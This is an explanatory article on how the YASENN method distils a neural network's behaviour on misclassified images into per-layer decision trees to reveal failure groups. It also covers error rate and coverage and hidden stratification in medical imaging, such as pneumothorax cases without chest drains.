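# Finding recurring error patterns in an accurate image classifier by distilling its misclassified images

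## Classifiers, misclassified images and distillation: the background

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and misclassify only a few in a hundred easy images. Some of those mistakes share a cause. Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (*YASENN*, 2018) took a network that classified 98.1% of its handwritten test digits correctly and fitted a simple model to the network's behaviour on misclassified images alone. This produced groups of images, one of which contained digits that look like both a 4 and a 9.

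YASENN stands for "Yet Another System Explaining Neural Networks". The method combines several older techniques and works on the values a network computes before its final answer.

### What a classifier outputs

For each image, the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one favours its class. To turn logits into probabilities, networks usually apply the softmax function: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write the probability $q_i$ of class $i$, given the logits $z$, in a form that reduces in the ordinary case to

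$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network has only three classes, 4, 9 and 7, and gives an image the logits 5, 3 and 1 for them. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2, so the probabilities are 0.867 for 4, 0.117 for 9 and 0.016 for 7. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here 4. If the person who wrote the digit meant a 9, the prediction is an error, however high its probability. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

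If the logit for 9 rises from 3 to 4.9, the probabilities become 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01. The predicted class is still 4, but 9 is now almost as probable. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that when several classes get high probabilities, the image may lie close to a decision boundary, the border at which the predicted class changes. The second-best class is also informative. In *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2018) give the example of two digits that a network labels 7. The second-best class may be 2 for one and 1 for the other, so an analyst can learn something about the two shapes that the shared label doesn't show.

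### Accuracy and the MNIST digits

Accuracy is the fraction of images whose predicted class matches their label. Developers measure it on a test set, which is labelled images kept out of training, because a network can fit its training images closely and do worse on new ones.

The digits in the YASENN experiment come from MNIST, a collection of handwriting from US Census Bureau employees and high school students that researchers assembled in the early 1990s. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. An accuracy of 98.1% therefore means about 190 errors on the test set, which is unremarkable for MNIST. Xu and colleagues used a LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s, with 98.23% accuracy, or 177 errors. One network that Hinton and colleagues trained made 67 errors, and the best single networks make about 25.

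A classifier's error set consists of the images whose labels disagree with its predictions. A disagreement does not always mean that the classifier is wrong, because at least four of the MNIST labels are mistaken.

### What a confusion matrix leaves out

The usual way to look past the single accuracy figure is a confusion matrix, a table that counts every combination of true and predicted class. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which deals with the automatic labelling of text documents, defines its entries as

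$$M_{ab} = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = a,\ \hat{y}_i = b\}$$

that is, the number of items with label $a$ and prediction $b$. Rows stand for labels and columns for predictions. Correct answers lie on the diagonal and errors everywhere else. For ten digits there are 90 cells off the diagonal, so 190 errors would come to about two per cell if they were evenly spread, and a cell with a dozen stands out at once.

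Of the 20 practitioners whom *Neo* (2021) surveyed, 14 named model evaluation as their main reason for building confusion matrices, and 7 said the matrices help them find error patterns.

But a cell holds only a count, so it combines errors with different causes. The cell for fours predicted as 9 might contain twelve images, of which eight are fours with a closed top, three are so faint that half the stroke is missing, and one has a wrong label. The matrix can also separate errors with the same cause. If one writer draws a closed, angular 4 and another draws a 9 with nearly the same shape, the network may get both wrong, and the two errors then fall in different cells.

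People who work with these matrices tend to start with them and then look at individual examples. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) picks the three classes that its model recognises least often, finds the class each is most often mistaken for, and displays sample images from both. *When F1 Is Not Enough* has reviewers read five documents for each major error pattern, and up to ten if the cause is still unclear. Analysts using *ConfusionFlow* (2019), a tool for tracking confusions over time, saw that mistakes between the classes 9 and 4 behaved quite differently under two ways of choosing which examples to label, and next looked at individual instances.

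In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) build a confusion matrix for each hidden layer of a network and treat it as a graph, with classes as nodes and confusions as links. In their data, the network used seasonal colour to tell tree species apart. Somebody had to look at the pictures to find this out, because it concerns what is in them.

### Reading the errors one by one

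One approach is to examine every error, as Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did in *When does dough become a bagel?* for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their model made 676 apparent mistakes on a subset of 20,000 images. A panel of five reviewed them using a purpose-built tool, a labelling guide and occasional image searches, and discussed new predictions when they disagreed. They found that in 298 cases the prediction was correct or unclear, or the original label was wrong. They judged 40.7% of the remaining 378 mistakes to be "major", meaning obviously wrong to a person who understands the classes.

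A confusion matrix would not have given them this, but the review required a lot of expert attention. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) object that such a review takes too long to repeat for many models, needs reviewers trained on fine class distinctions, and gives inconsistent results, since even the same reviewer may sort the same error differently on another day. They ran their own program on 962 models to sort errors automatically into types that people had defined beforehand. The program leaves an error unexplained if nobody has listed its cause.

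A patient person can look through 190 misclassified MNIST digits in less than an hour, so time is not the main obstacle to inspecting them by hand. The bigger problem is that looking at a digit shows how it appears to a person, not how the network processed it. Two misshapen nines may look alike to a person even though the network processed them quite differently before giving the same wrong answer. To group errors by how the network processed them, an analyst needs data from inside the network.

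### Layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first list is the image's pixel values, 784 of them for an MNIST digit. In a convolutional layer, the kind most associated with images, a small grid of weights slides across the image. With a 5 by 5 grid, the layer multiplies each of the 25 pixels under it by the matching weight, adds up the products, and moves the grid one pixel along. The sum is large where the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical stroke. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, so they can detect larger shapes, such as a loop. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels.

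A layer's activations on an image are the numbers the layer produces for that image. Zharov and colleagues write $a^\ell(\mathbf{x})$ for the activations of layer $\ell$ on the image $\mathbf{x}$. These start with the raw pixels, $a^0(\mathbf{x})$, and end with the logits, $a^M(\mathbf{x})$, where $M$ is the number of layers.

There are too many activations to read. Sliding a 5-by-5 grid over a 28-by-28 image gives 24 by 24 positions, or 576 numbers, so a layer with 20 such grids gives 11,520 numbers for one digit. A method that groups images by their activations has to reduce these numbers to a shorter form, and YASENN does this with decision trees.

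### Decision trees

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules. *Decision Trees*, a guide in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, gives a small example that classifies iris flowers by petal width. The tree assigns a flower to class 0 if its petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, to class 1 if it is wider than 0.80 cm but at most 1.75 cm, and to class 2 otherwise. The endpoints of the rules are called leaves, and this tree has three. Every flower ends up in exactly one leaf, so the tree also sorts its inputs into groups, which can be identified by leaf number.

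In a regression tree, the leaves hold numbers instead of classes. If the tree is fitted with squared error, each leaf stores the average target value of the training examples that reached it, and the tree predicts that average for every new input that reaches the same leaf. With several targets, such as ten logits, each leaf stores ten averages.

The fitting procedure builds the tree from the top. At each node it tries the available features $j$ and thresholds $t$, splits the $n$ examples at the node into a left part (feature $j$ at most $t$) and a right part, and computes

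$$G = \frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n} H_{\text{left}} + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n} H_{\text{right}}$$

where $H$ measures how mixed a part is. For regression, $H$ is the mean squared distance of the targets from their average. The procedure keeps the split with the lowest $G$ and repeats the search in both halves until it reaches a limit, such as a maximum depth or a minimum gain per split. A tree of depth two has at most four leaves.

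This search is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each step without checking whether a worse one would lead to a better tree. The same guide warns that small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree, and that trees overfit when each leaf has few examples. Both warnings matter when fitting trees to a couple of hundred misclassified digits.

### Gradient boosting

A single shallow tree is a crude approximation. Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001) described in *Greedy function approximation*, adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Johansson, in *An intuitive explanation of gradient boosting*, starts with the simplest model, a constant equal to the mean of the targets, and then fits a small tree to the residuals, the differences between targets and predictions. Adding this tree's output to the constant improves the prediction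 and leaves smaller residuals for the next tree to fit.

Suppose the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the targets 2, 4, 9 and 13. The mean target is 7, so predicting it for every input leaves residuals of −5, −3, 2 and 6. The best tree with a single split separates the first two inputs from the last two and stores their average residuals, −4 and 4. Adding these to the mean gives predictions of 3, 3, 11 and 11, with residuals of −1, 1, −2 and 2. The best second tree separates the last input from the other three. The sum of squared residuals falls from 74 to 10 with the first tree and to about 4.7 with the second.

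In calculus, the negative gradient of the error gives the direction in which a prediction should move to reduce the error fastest. For squared error, this is the residual, up to a factor of two. For other measures of error, the trees fit the negative gradient instead of the residual.

The order of the trees matters in such a model. The second tree in the example captures what the first tree missed, so it is of little use for understanding the targets by themselves.

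### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large collection of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave it its current name and form in 2015.

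They argue that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong classes carry useful information. One handwritten 2 may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are reversed. Both images have the label "2", but the teacher's output also shows which of them resembles a 3. Because such tiny probabilities hardly affect ordinary training, Hinton and colleagues divide all logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 5, 3 and 1 from the earlier example give 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the smaller values become easier to learn from. The 2006 group's line of work had already used an alternative, which skips the probabilities and minimises the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues show that the two methods are nearly equivalent at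 high temperatures, provided that the logits for each image average zero.

On MNIST, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained normally and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs.

That experiment aimed to produce a model that needed less computation. Distillation can also help explain a network, if the student is a model that people can read. Zharov and colleagues cite a precedent from 1996, when Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained networks. What the student should learn depends on its purpose. Suh and Jha want accuracy, so they train on a weighted mix of the teacher's outputs and the true labels, which can help the student avoid the teacher's mistakes. A student meant to explain a network has to reproduce its mistakes as well, so it should be trained on the network's outputs alone.

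The student learns from a set of images called the transfer set, which the analyst can choose freely. When Hinton and colleagues removed all the threes from the transfer set, the student still recognised most of the threes in the test set, and it got 98.6% of them right after they corrected a single offset for that class. When they kept only sevens and eights, the student misclassified 47.3% of the test set, or 13.2% after a similar correction. A student can thus learn a good deal about images it never saw, but its answers on them need checking. An analyst who cares about one kind of image can restrict the transfer set to that kind, for example by using only the error set.

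## Why high accuracy can hide a group of failures

Fitting a student to the error set alone is useful only if some of the errors share a pattern. An accuracy of 98.1% doesn't show whether they do. The 190 errors could be spread across every kind of digit, with a few from each, or a third of them could come from one unusual shape that the network usually gets wrong.

### Error rate and error coverage

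Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, define the quantities needed to tell these cases apart. Take a classifier $h$, a test set $S$ and a group $C$ of images from it. The error rate of the group is the fraction of its images that the classifier gets wrong:

$$ER(C) = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}\{h(x) \neq y\}}{|C|}$$

The error coverage of the group is the fraction of all errors in the test set that fall in it:

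$$EC(C) = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}\{h(x) \neq y\}}{\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}\{h(x) \neq y\}}$$

The base error rate is the error rate of the whole test set, $BER = ER(S)$, or 1 minus the accuracy.

Suppose that 60 of the 190 errors fall in a group of 100 images.

| | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 100 | 60 | 60% | 31.6% |
| All other images | 9,900 | 130 | 1.3% | 68.4% |
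| Whole test set | 10,000 | 190 | 1.9% | 100% |

The classifier gets most of the group wrong, but its overall accuracy is still 98.1%. Fixing all 60 errors in the group would raise that only to 98.7%.

A group needs both high error rate and high error coverage to be worth describing. A single misclassified image has an error rate of 100% but covers only 0.5% of the errors. The whole test set covers all of them, but its error rate is only 1.9%. Singla and colleagues therefore rank groups by the product of the two measures, which is 0.19 for the group in the table, 0.02 for the whole test set and 0.005 for the single image.

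In one reported example from ImageNet, a standard network misclassified 30.9% of the images labelled "purse". The error rate was 41.8% among purses that scored low on a visual feature resembling a buckle, and these images accounted for 64% of the purse errors. They therefore made up about 47% of the purse images, so this group is large and its error rate is only moderately worse than average.

An analyst can calculate error coverage from the misclassified images alone, but the error rate also requires the correctly classified images, because its denominator includes them.

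### Scattered errors, hard classes and failure groups

If the 190 errors fell on images at random, a group of 100 would contain about two errors, and 60 errors would be practically impossible. Small groups are harder to judge. Randomly dividing the test set into 1,000 groups of ten would put two or more errors in about 15 of them, giving each of those groups an error rate of at least 20% by chance.

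One safeguard is to compare the groups with random groups of the same size. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, clustered X-rays by how much fine detail and how much broad shading each image contains, and measured the classifier's AUC in each cluster. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and proportions of diseased cases, in some settings almost twice as much. At least some of the failures were therefore concentrated in particular clusters.

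A hard class is a different matter. If a network misreads 5% of all nines, whatever their shape, the confusion matrix shows it, and "nines" is already the full description. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, exclude such cases by comparing images within one class. An attribute counts as a source of systematic error if

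$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$$

where $e$ is the error rate, the first set contains the images of class $y$ that have the attribute, and the second contains those of the same class that lack it.

Hard classes can still go unnoticed when developers publish only an average. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. Two of the models detected none of 432 cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), although one of them found 64% of the cases of another condition. Both also had poor overall accuracy, at 52% and 53% on questions where guessing gives 50%. Reporting accuracy separately for each diagnosis is enough to expose a failure like this, because the diagnosis is one of the labels.

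A group of failures inside a class has no label of its own, so the class's overall accuracy can hide it. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. It was right on 76.4% of the people labelled blond and 98.2% of the others, but both classes contained groups with much lower accuracy. In one group of blond people, accuracy was 33.8%, and the images that Yu and colleagues sampled from it all showed men. One group of people who were not blond had 75.7% accuracy, and its sampled images showed women in the style of old twentieth-century photographs.

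### The averaging argument

These cases follow from the way accuracy is calculated. If groups $C_1, \dots, C_K$ together make up the test set without overlapping, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|C_k|}{|S|}\,\bigl(1 - ER(C_k)\bigr)$$

so accuracy is an average over groups, weighted by their size. The group of 100 has a weight of 0.01, and its error rate can change accuracy by one percentage point at most. That is the first premise, and it is plain arithmetic. The second is that a describable group can be small, which is also hard to dispute: few people write a 7 in any one unusual way. The third is that errors can share a cause, so that they pile up in such a group. If all three hold, a high accuracy can't rule out a failure group.

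Accuracy does rule out some things. A group cannot contain more errors than the whole test set, so

$$ER(C) \leq BER \times \frac{|S|}{|C|}$$

An accuracy of 98.1% on 10,000 test images means 190 errors. A group of 1,000 images can then have an error rate of at most 19%, but every image in a group of 190 or fewer could be misclassified. High overall accuracy therefore limits the error rate in large groups, but barely limits it in groups smaller than 2% of the test set.

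Only the third premise needs evidence from real classifiers, and Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues provide some in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025). They grouped medical images by appearance and by the classifier's predictions, without using the true labels. A classifier that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays was around 90% accurate on most groups, but below 60% on some. Comparing patients by 20 recorded attributes, such as sex, age and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low. In a set of skin images, they found a group of 738 that the classifier got right only 5% of the time. This group made up 1.1% of the 68,496 test images, so its roughly 700 errors lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

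An accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have a failure group. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, a study that the AI vendor Harrison.ai presents on its website, tested a pneumothorax detector with an AUC of 0.981 and found that it performed no worse, within a set margin, in any of the subgroups examined. The result covers only those subgroups, so the detector could still fail on a group that nobody thought to examine.

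### Does a group of 100 images matter?

If every error does equal harm and the classifier meets the same mix of images in use as in the test, then 60 errors in 10,000 images are equally bad whichever images they fall on. These conditions roughly hold for MNIST digits.

In medicine, the first condition often fails. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call it a "rough medical truism" that serious diseases are less common than mild ones. A small group may therefore contain the most harmful errors. If each error in the group of 100 did ten times as much harm as an error elsewhere, that 1% of the images would account for 82% of the total harm. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, testing on subsets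 is an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

The mix of images can change too. Suppose a bank reads cheques in a region where the awkward digit shape is common, so the group makes up 10% of the inputs instead of 1%. If the error rates inside and outside the group stay at 60% and 1.3%, the overall error rate becomes 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 1.3%, or 7.2%. Accuracy drops from 98.1% to 92.8% even though the network hasn't changed. If the group made up 30% of the inputs, accuracy would be about 81%.

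### Three origins of failure groups

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) surveyed reported failures and sorted them by cause into three common types, to test methods for finding such groups.

**Rare subgroups.** Training minimises the average error over the training images, so a subgroup that makes up 1% of them has little influence on what the network learns, just as a small group has little influence on a test score. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which occur in the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the 643 cases but, by these figures, about seven of the roughly twelve fractures that the model missed.

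**Reliance on a correlated feature.** If something in the images usually accompanies a class, the network may learn to look for that instead of the class itself. It then fails on images where only one of the two is present. Eyuboglu and colleagues mention models that predicted a person's gender from a photograph of the iris and may have been responding to mascara. Such a model would tend to misclassify women without mascara and men with it, two failure groups with the same cause. Singla and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the network depends too heavily on a feature that does belong to the class, such as the buckles on purses.

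Labels can be wrong more often in one subgroup than elsewhere. A network trained on them learns the wrong answer for that subgroup, and wrong test labels can make correct predictions look like errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that in a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", only 60% of the images with worn joints were labelled "abnormal". The classifier's AUC was 0.76 for these images and 0.91 overall. They suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant when writing reports. Worn joints were common in this collection, so a failure group does not have to be small.

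Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also name subtle visual differences as a cause. Another cause is images that people can reasonably read as either of two classes.

Liu and colleagues deliberately reproduced all three types. They trained one chest X-ray classifier on data in which medical devices appeared mostly in patients without a collapsed lung. For another, side views made up only 2% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart. For a third, they reversed 30% of the labels on front views with a finding. They then searched for the affected images with a method that groups images by appearance, labels and predictions, and counted how many of the top ten images in its best group had the planted attribute. The averages were 5.7 for the correlated feature, 6.2 for the rare view and 6.7 for the noisy labels, compared with 4.7, 3.0 and 6.7 per ten among all misclassified images. Grouping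 therefore helped most with the rare view and did not help with the noisy labels.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A well-known failure group in medical imaging comes from the 2019 work of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who introduced the term "hidden stratification" for data with unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a model's training and performance. One of their examples was pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out.

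The classifier was a public copy of a well-known network for the ChestX-ray14 collection, which has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The labels recorded only whether a pneumothorax was present, so the radiologist marked which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

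Eighty percent of the cases had a drain. The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result for the original network, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The positive predictive value, the fraction of positive predictions that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

The network thus did best on patients whom doctors had already treated. A treated pneumothorax is usually harmless, but an untreated one can kill, so a detector would be most useful for the patients on whom the network did worse. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve such a model based on its overall performance.

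They also checked whether a program could have found the group without the radiologist. They clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's activations just before its final output, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. The same procedure helped little with the bone and joint X-rays, where the subgroups of interest were about equally common in both clusters.

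A gap between two groups doesn't prove what caused it, because attributes overlap. With collapsed lungs, the gap might exist because patients with drains had larger collapses, which are easier to see. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that, in mammograms, architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after allowing for breast density, race and age.

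Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, make that explanation less likely. They tested eight large pretrained image models on a different collection, training only a final layer for the task, and the models reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96. Among the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, the models detected 84% to 97% when a chest tube was present and 44% to 58% when it was not. When the models had to outline the collapsed area, they performed poorly in both groups, and a tube gave no consistent advantage. If the images with tubes had simply shown the collapse more clearly, the outlines should have been better too.

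The size of the gap depends on the model. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compares models trained on images paired with text and reports better results on images with drains for all but one of them. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a new final layer for one such model, MedCLIP, and measured AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a difference of only 0.028. But they relied on a program to mark the drains in patients without a pneumothorax, and when they inspected five images, three marked "no drain" contained one. Such mistakes mix the two groups, so the true gap may differ from the one they measured.

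## Imitating a network with one small decision tree per layer

A failure group inside a class has no label of its own, so an analyst needs another way to sort the images, such as by how the network processes them. YASENN does this by fitting one small decision tree to each layer and grouping images that land in the same leaf of every tree. A separate step then describes in readable terms what the images in a group have in common. Zharov and colleagues call the two steps compression and inspection.

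### From activations to a code

The activations of an image $\mathbf{x}$, from the raw pixels to the logits, form a sequence that Zharov and colleagues call its stream:

$$S(\mathbf{x}) = [a^0(\mathbf{x}), a^1(\mathbf{x}), \dots, a^M(\mathbf{x})]$$

The MNIST network has three convolutional layers, each with 16 outputs per position, and a final layer that computes the ten logits. The stream of a single digit therefore contains 784 pixel values, then 10,816, 9,216 and 7,744 activations, and ten logits, or 28,570 numbers in all.

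Comparing two such streams directly is hard because there is no natural distance between them. A difference of 1 in a pixel doesn't mean the same as a difference of 1 in a late activation. Deep k-nearest neighbours, the method Zharov and colleagues consider closest to theirs, has to assume a distance within each layer. A decision tree doesn't need a distance because each split only compares one activation with a threshold.

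YASENN fits a regression tree to the pixels and to every layer except the last, whose activations are the logits that the trees have to predict. These layer trees are $T^0, \dots, T^{M-1}$. Each has a function $q^\ell$ that gives the number of the leaf an image reaches. The code of an image is the list of its leaf numbers:

$$DS(\mathbf{x}) = [q^0(a^0(\mathbf{x})), \dots, q^{M-1}(a^{M-1}(\mathbf{x}))]$$

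$DS$ stands for "discretized stream", the paper's name for the code. For the MNIST network, the code consists of four numbers, each from 1 to 4 when the trees have depth two. The trees predict an image's logits by combining the values from its leaves, so they give the same prediction for all images with the same code. The network's own logits for those images can still differ.

### The algorithm, line by line

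The fitting procedure is gradient boosting, with the difference that each tree works on the activations of its own layer:

1. Run all $N$ images through the network, and record their logits $NN(\mathbf{x}_i)$ and the activations of every layer.
2. Start with the same prediction for every image, the mean logits: $\hat{Y}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j NN(\mathbf{x}_j)$.
3. For each image, compute the gradient of the squared error with respect to the prediction. Up to a factor of two, this is $G_i = \hat{Y}_i - NN(\mathbf{x}_i)$.
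4. Fit a regression tree that predicts $G_i$ from the activations of the current layer, beginning with the pixels.
5. Subtract the tree's output from the prediction: $\hat{Y}_i \leftarrow \hat{Y}_i - T^\ell(a^\ell(\mathbf{x}_i))$.
6. Move to the next layer and repeat steps 3 to 5, until every layer before the last has a tree.

The true labels appear nowhere in this procedure. The trees learn what the network computes, whether or not it is correct.

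Zharov and colleagues also recommend giving each tree a multiplier, as Friedman did in the original boosting algorithm. With squared error, the multiplier makes no difference on the images used for fitting. Each leaf already holds the average of its targets, so the best multiplier is 1.

### An example with four images

This example has four images, A to D, and two classes, 4 and 9. The network gives the images the logits (6, 2), (5, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 5), so it classifies A and B as 4 and C and D as 9. Their mean is (4, 4). There are two layer trees, one for the pixels and one for the first hidden layer, and each has a single split. The table tracks the residuals, which are the negative gradients.

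| Image | Logits (4, 9) | Residual from the mean | Leaf in tree one | Residual after tree one | Leaf in tree two | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | (2, −2) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | [1, 1] |
| B | (5, 3) | (1, −1) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 2 | [1, 2] |
| C | (2, 6) | (−2, 2) | 2 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 2 | [2, 2] |
| D | (3, 5) | (−1, 1) | 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | [2, 1] |

The first tree separates A and B from C and D, perhaps by testing a pixel at the top of the digit that is dark when the loop is closed. The average residuals in its two leaves are (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). Adding them changes the prediction to (5.5, 2.5) for A and B and to (2.5, 5.5) for C and D, and the sum of squared residuals drops from 20 to 2.

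The remaining residuals are equal for A and D, and B and C both have the same residual with its signs reversed. Tree two therefore puts A and D in one leaf and B and C in the other, if some activation in its layer allows this split. The predictions then match the logits exactly.

A and D share a leaf because, for both images, the network favours 4 a little more than tree one predicted, even though A is the clearest 4 and D is a doubtful 9. The meaning of a later number depends on the earlier ones, so only the whole code identifies a group. With thousands of images instead of four, many share each code.

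The pseudocode in the YASENN paper contains a sign error. It defines $G_i$ as $NN(\mathbf{x}_i) - \hat{Y}_i$, which is the residual, but then subtracts the tree's output as if $G_i$ were the gradient. In the example, this would move the prediction for A and B from (4, 4) to (2.5, 5.5), away from their logits. Tree two would then make the same split as tree one, and only two codes would remain. Zharov and colleagues almost certainly ran a correct version, because their trees agree closely with the network on film reviews. Anyone implementing the pseudocode has to change one of the two signs.

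### Why one tree per layer

Zharov and colleagues use one small decision tree per layer. Giving all activations to a single tree would be simpler, but that tree might use only the last layers, whose activations are most closely related to the logits. It could then ignore the early activations, which are easier to interpret because they are simple transformations of the image.

*Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (Mouton and Davel, 2022) provides indirect evidence that a greedy search over all layers at once would find its best splits near the end of the network, although Mouton and Davel did not test this. They trained networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST and recorded which units in each layer were on, meaning above zero, for each image. They then fitted a separate classification tree to each layer's on-off patterns. The tree for the first hidden layer had 4,682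 splits on average and classified 89.6% of the test images correctly. The tree for the last hidden layer had only 9 splits, the minimum for ten classes, and classified 97.8% correctly, about the same as the network.

These figures also show that a very small tree can learn little from the early layers. If an accurate tree for the first hidden layer takes thousands of splits, one with two or four leaves can make only a coarse distinction there. The first numbers in a YASENN code therefore record only coarse distinctions.

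Mouton and Davel also looked at images of different classes that share an on-off pattern. Such images help show whether grouping by activations brings similar images together. In the fifth hidden layer of a network with 20 units per layer, four oddly shaped fives had the same pattern as 3,221 threes. An oddly shaped seven shared its pattern with 45 ones. The network classified all its training images correctly, so its later layers still separated these digits. In the networks with 100 units per layer, no two classes shared a pattern in any layer.

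Whether using the hidden layers helps rule extraction depends on the task. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) compares two ways of turning a network into if-then rules. One fits a decision tree to the network's inputs and predictions. The other, the paper's own method ECLAIRE, finds rules about the activations of every hidden layer, then translates them into rules about the inputs. The table gives each method's fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network agree.

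| Task | Inputs only | Hidden layers (ECLAIRE) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial XOR task | 53.0% | 91.4% |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 93.0% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, histological subtype | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Recognising 26 letters | 60.3% | 55.7% |

In the XOR task, the class depends on whether exactly one of two features is above 0.5. Neither feature is informative alone, so a greedy tree finds no useful first split in the inputs, but the hidden layers already combine the two. The gain was small on the other tasks and negative on letters. Adding the raw inputs as a further layer raised the result for letters to 64.7%. YASENN includes the raw pixels from the start.

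### Why the trees are linked

YASENN could also fit each tree to the logits separately, but Zharov and colleagues link the trees because separate ones might learn the same distinction several times. For the four images, an unlinked second tree would be fitted to the original residuals and, if its layer allowed it, would separate A and B from C and D again. The codes would then be [1, 1] and [2, 2], which don't distinguish a clear 4 from a doubtful one.

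The paper also compares boosting to neural networks because both work in sequence. The comparison is loose, since a boosted tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, whereas a network layer transforms the previous layer's output and has no earlier prediction to correct.

Linking the trees also has a drawback, because a change in the first tree alters the targets of all later trees. Adding or removing a few images could therefore rearrange many groups. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that REM-D, an older method that works backwards through the layers and replaces each condition in a rule with rules about the layer below, was very unstable. On the XOR task it produced 3,337 rules on average, with a standard deviation of 6,281 across five training runs. They attribute this to decision trees' sensitivity to their training data, which multiplies with every replacement. YASENN passes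 only residuals from one tree to the next, so its trees do not grow in this way, but their splits can still shift.

### Why the trees predict logits

The trees could aim at the network's probabilities instead. Zharov and colleagues give two arguments for logits.

Softmax loses information, since adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is one argument for fitting trees to logits instead of probabilities, but a weak one, because the lost information has no effect on the classification. If one image has the logits (5, 3) and another (15, 13), the network gives both a probability of 0.88 for the first class. Their raw logits differ greatly, though, and a tree fitted to them may split on that difference. An easy remedy is to subtract each image's mean logit from its logits before fitting, which gives both images (1, −1). The YASENN algorithm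 subtracts only the mean over all images, which does not remove such differences.
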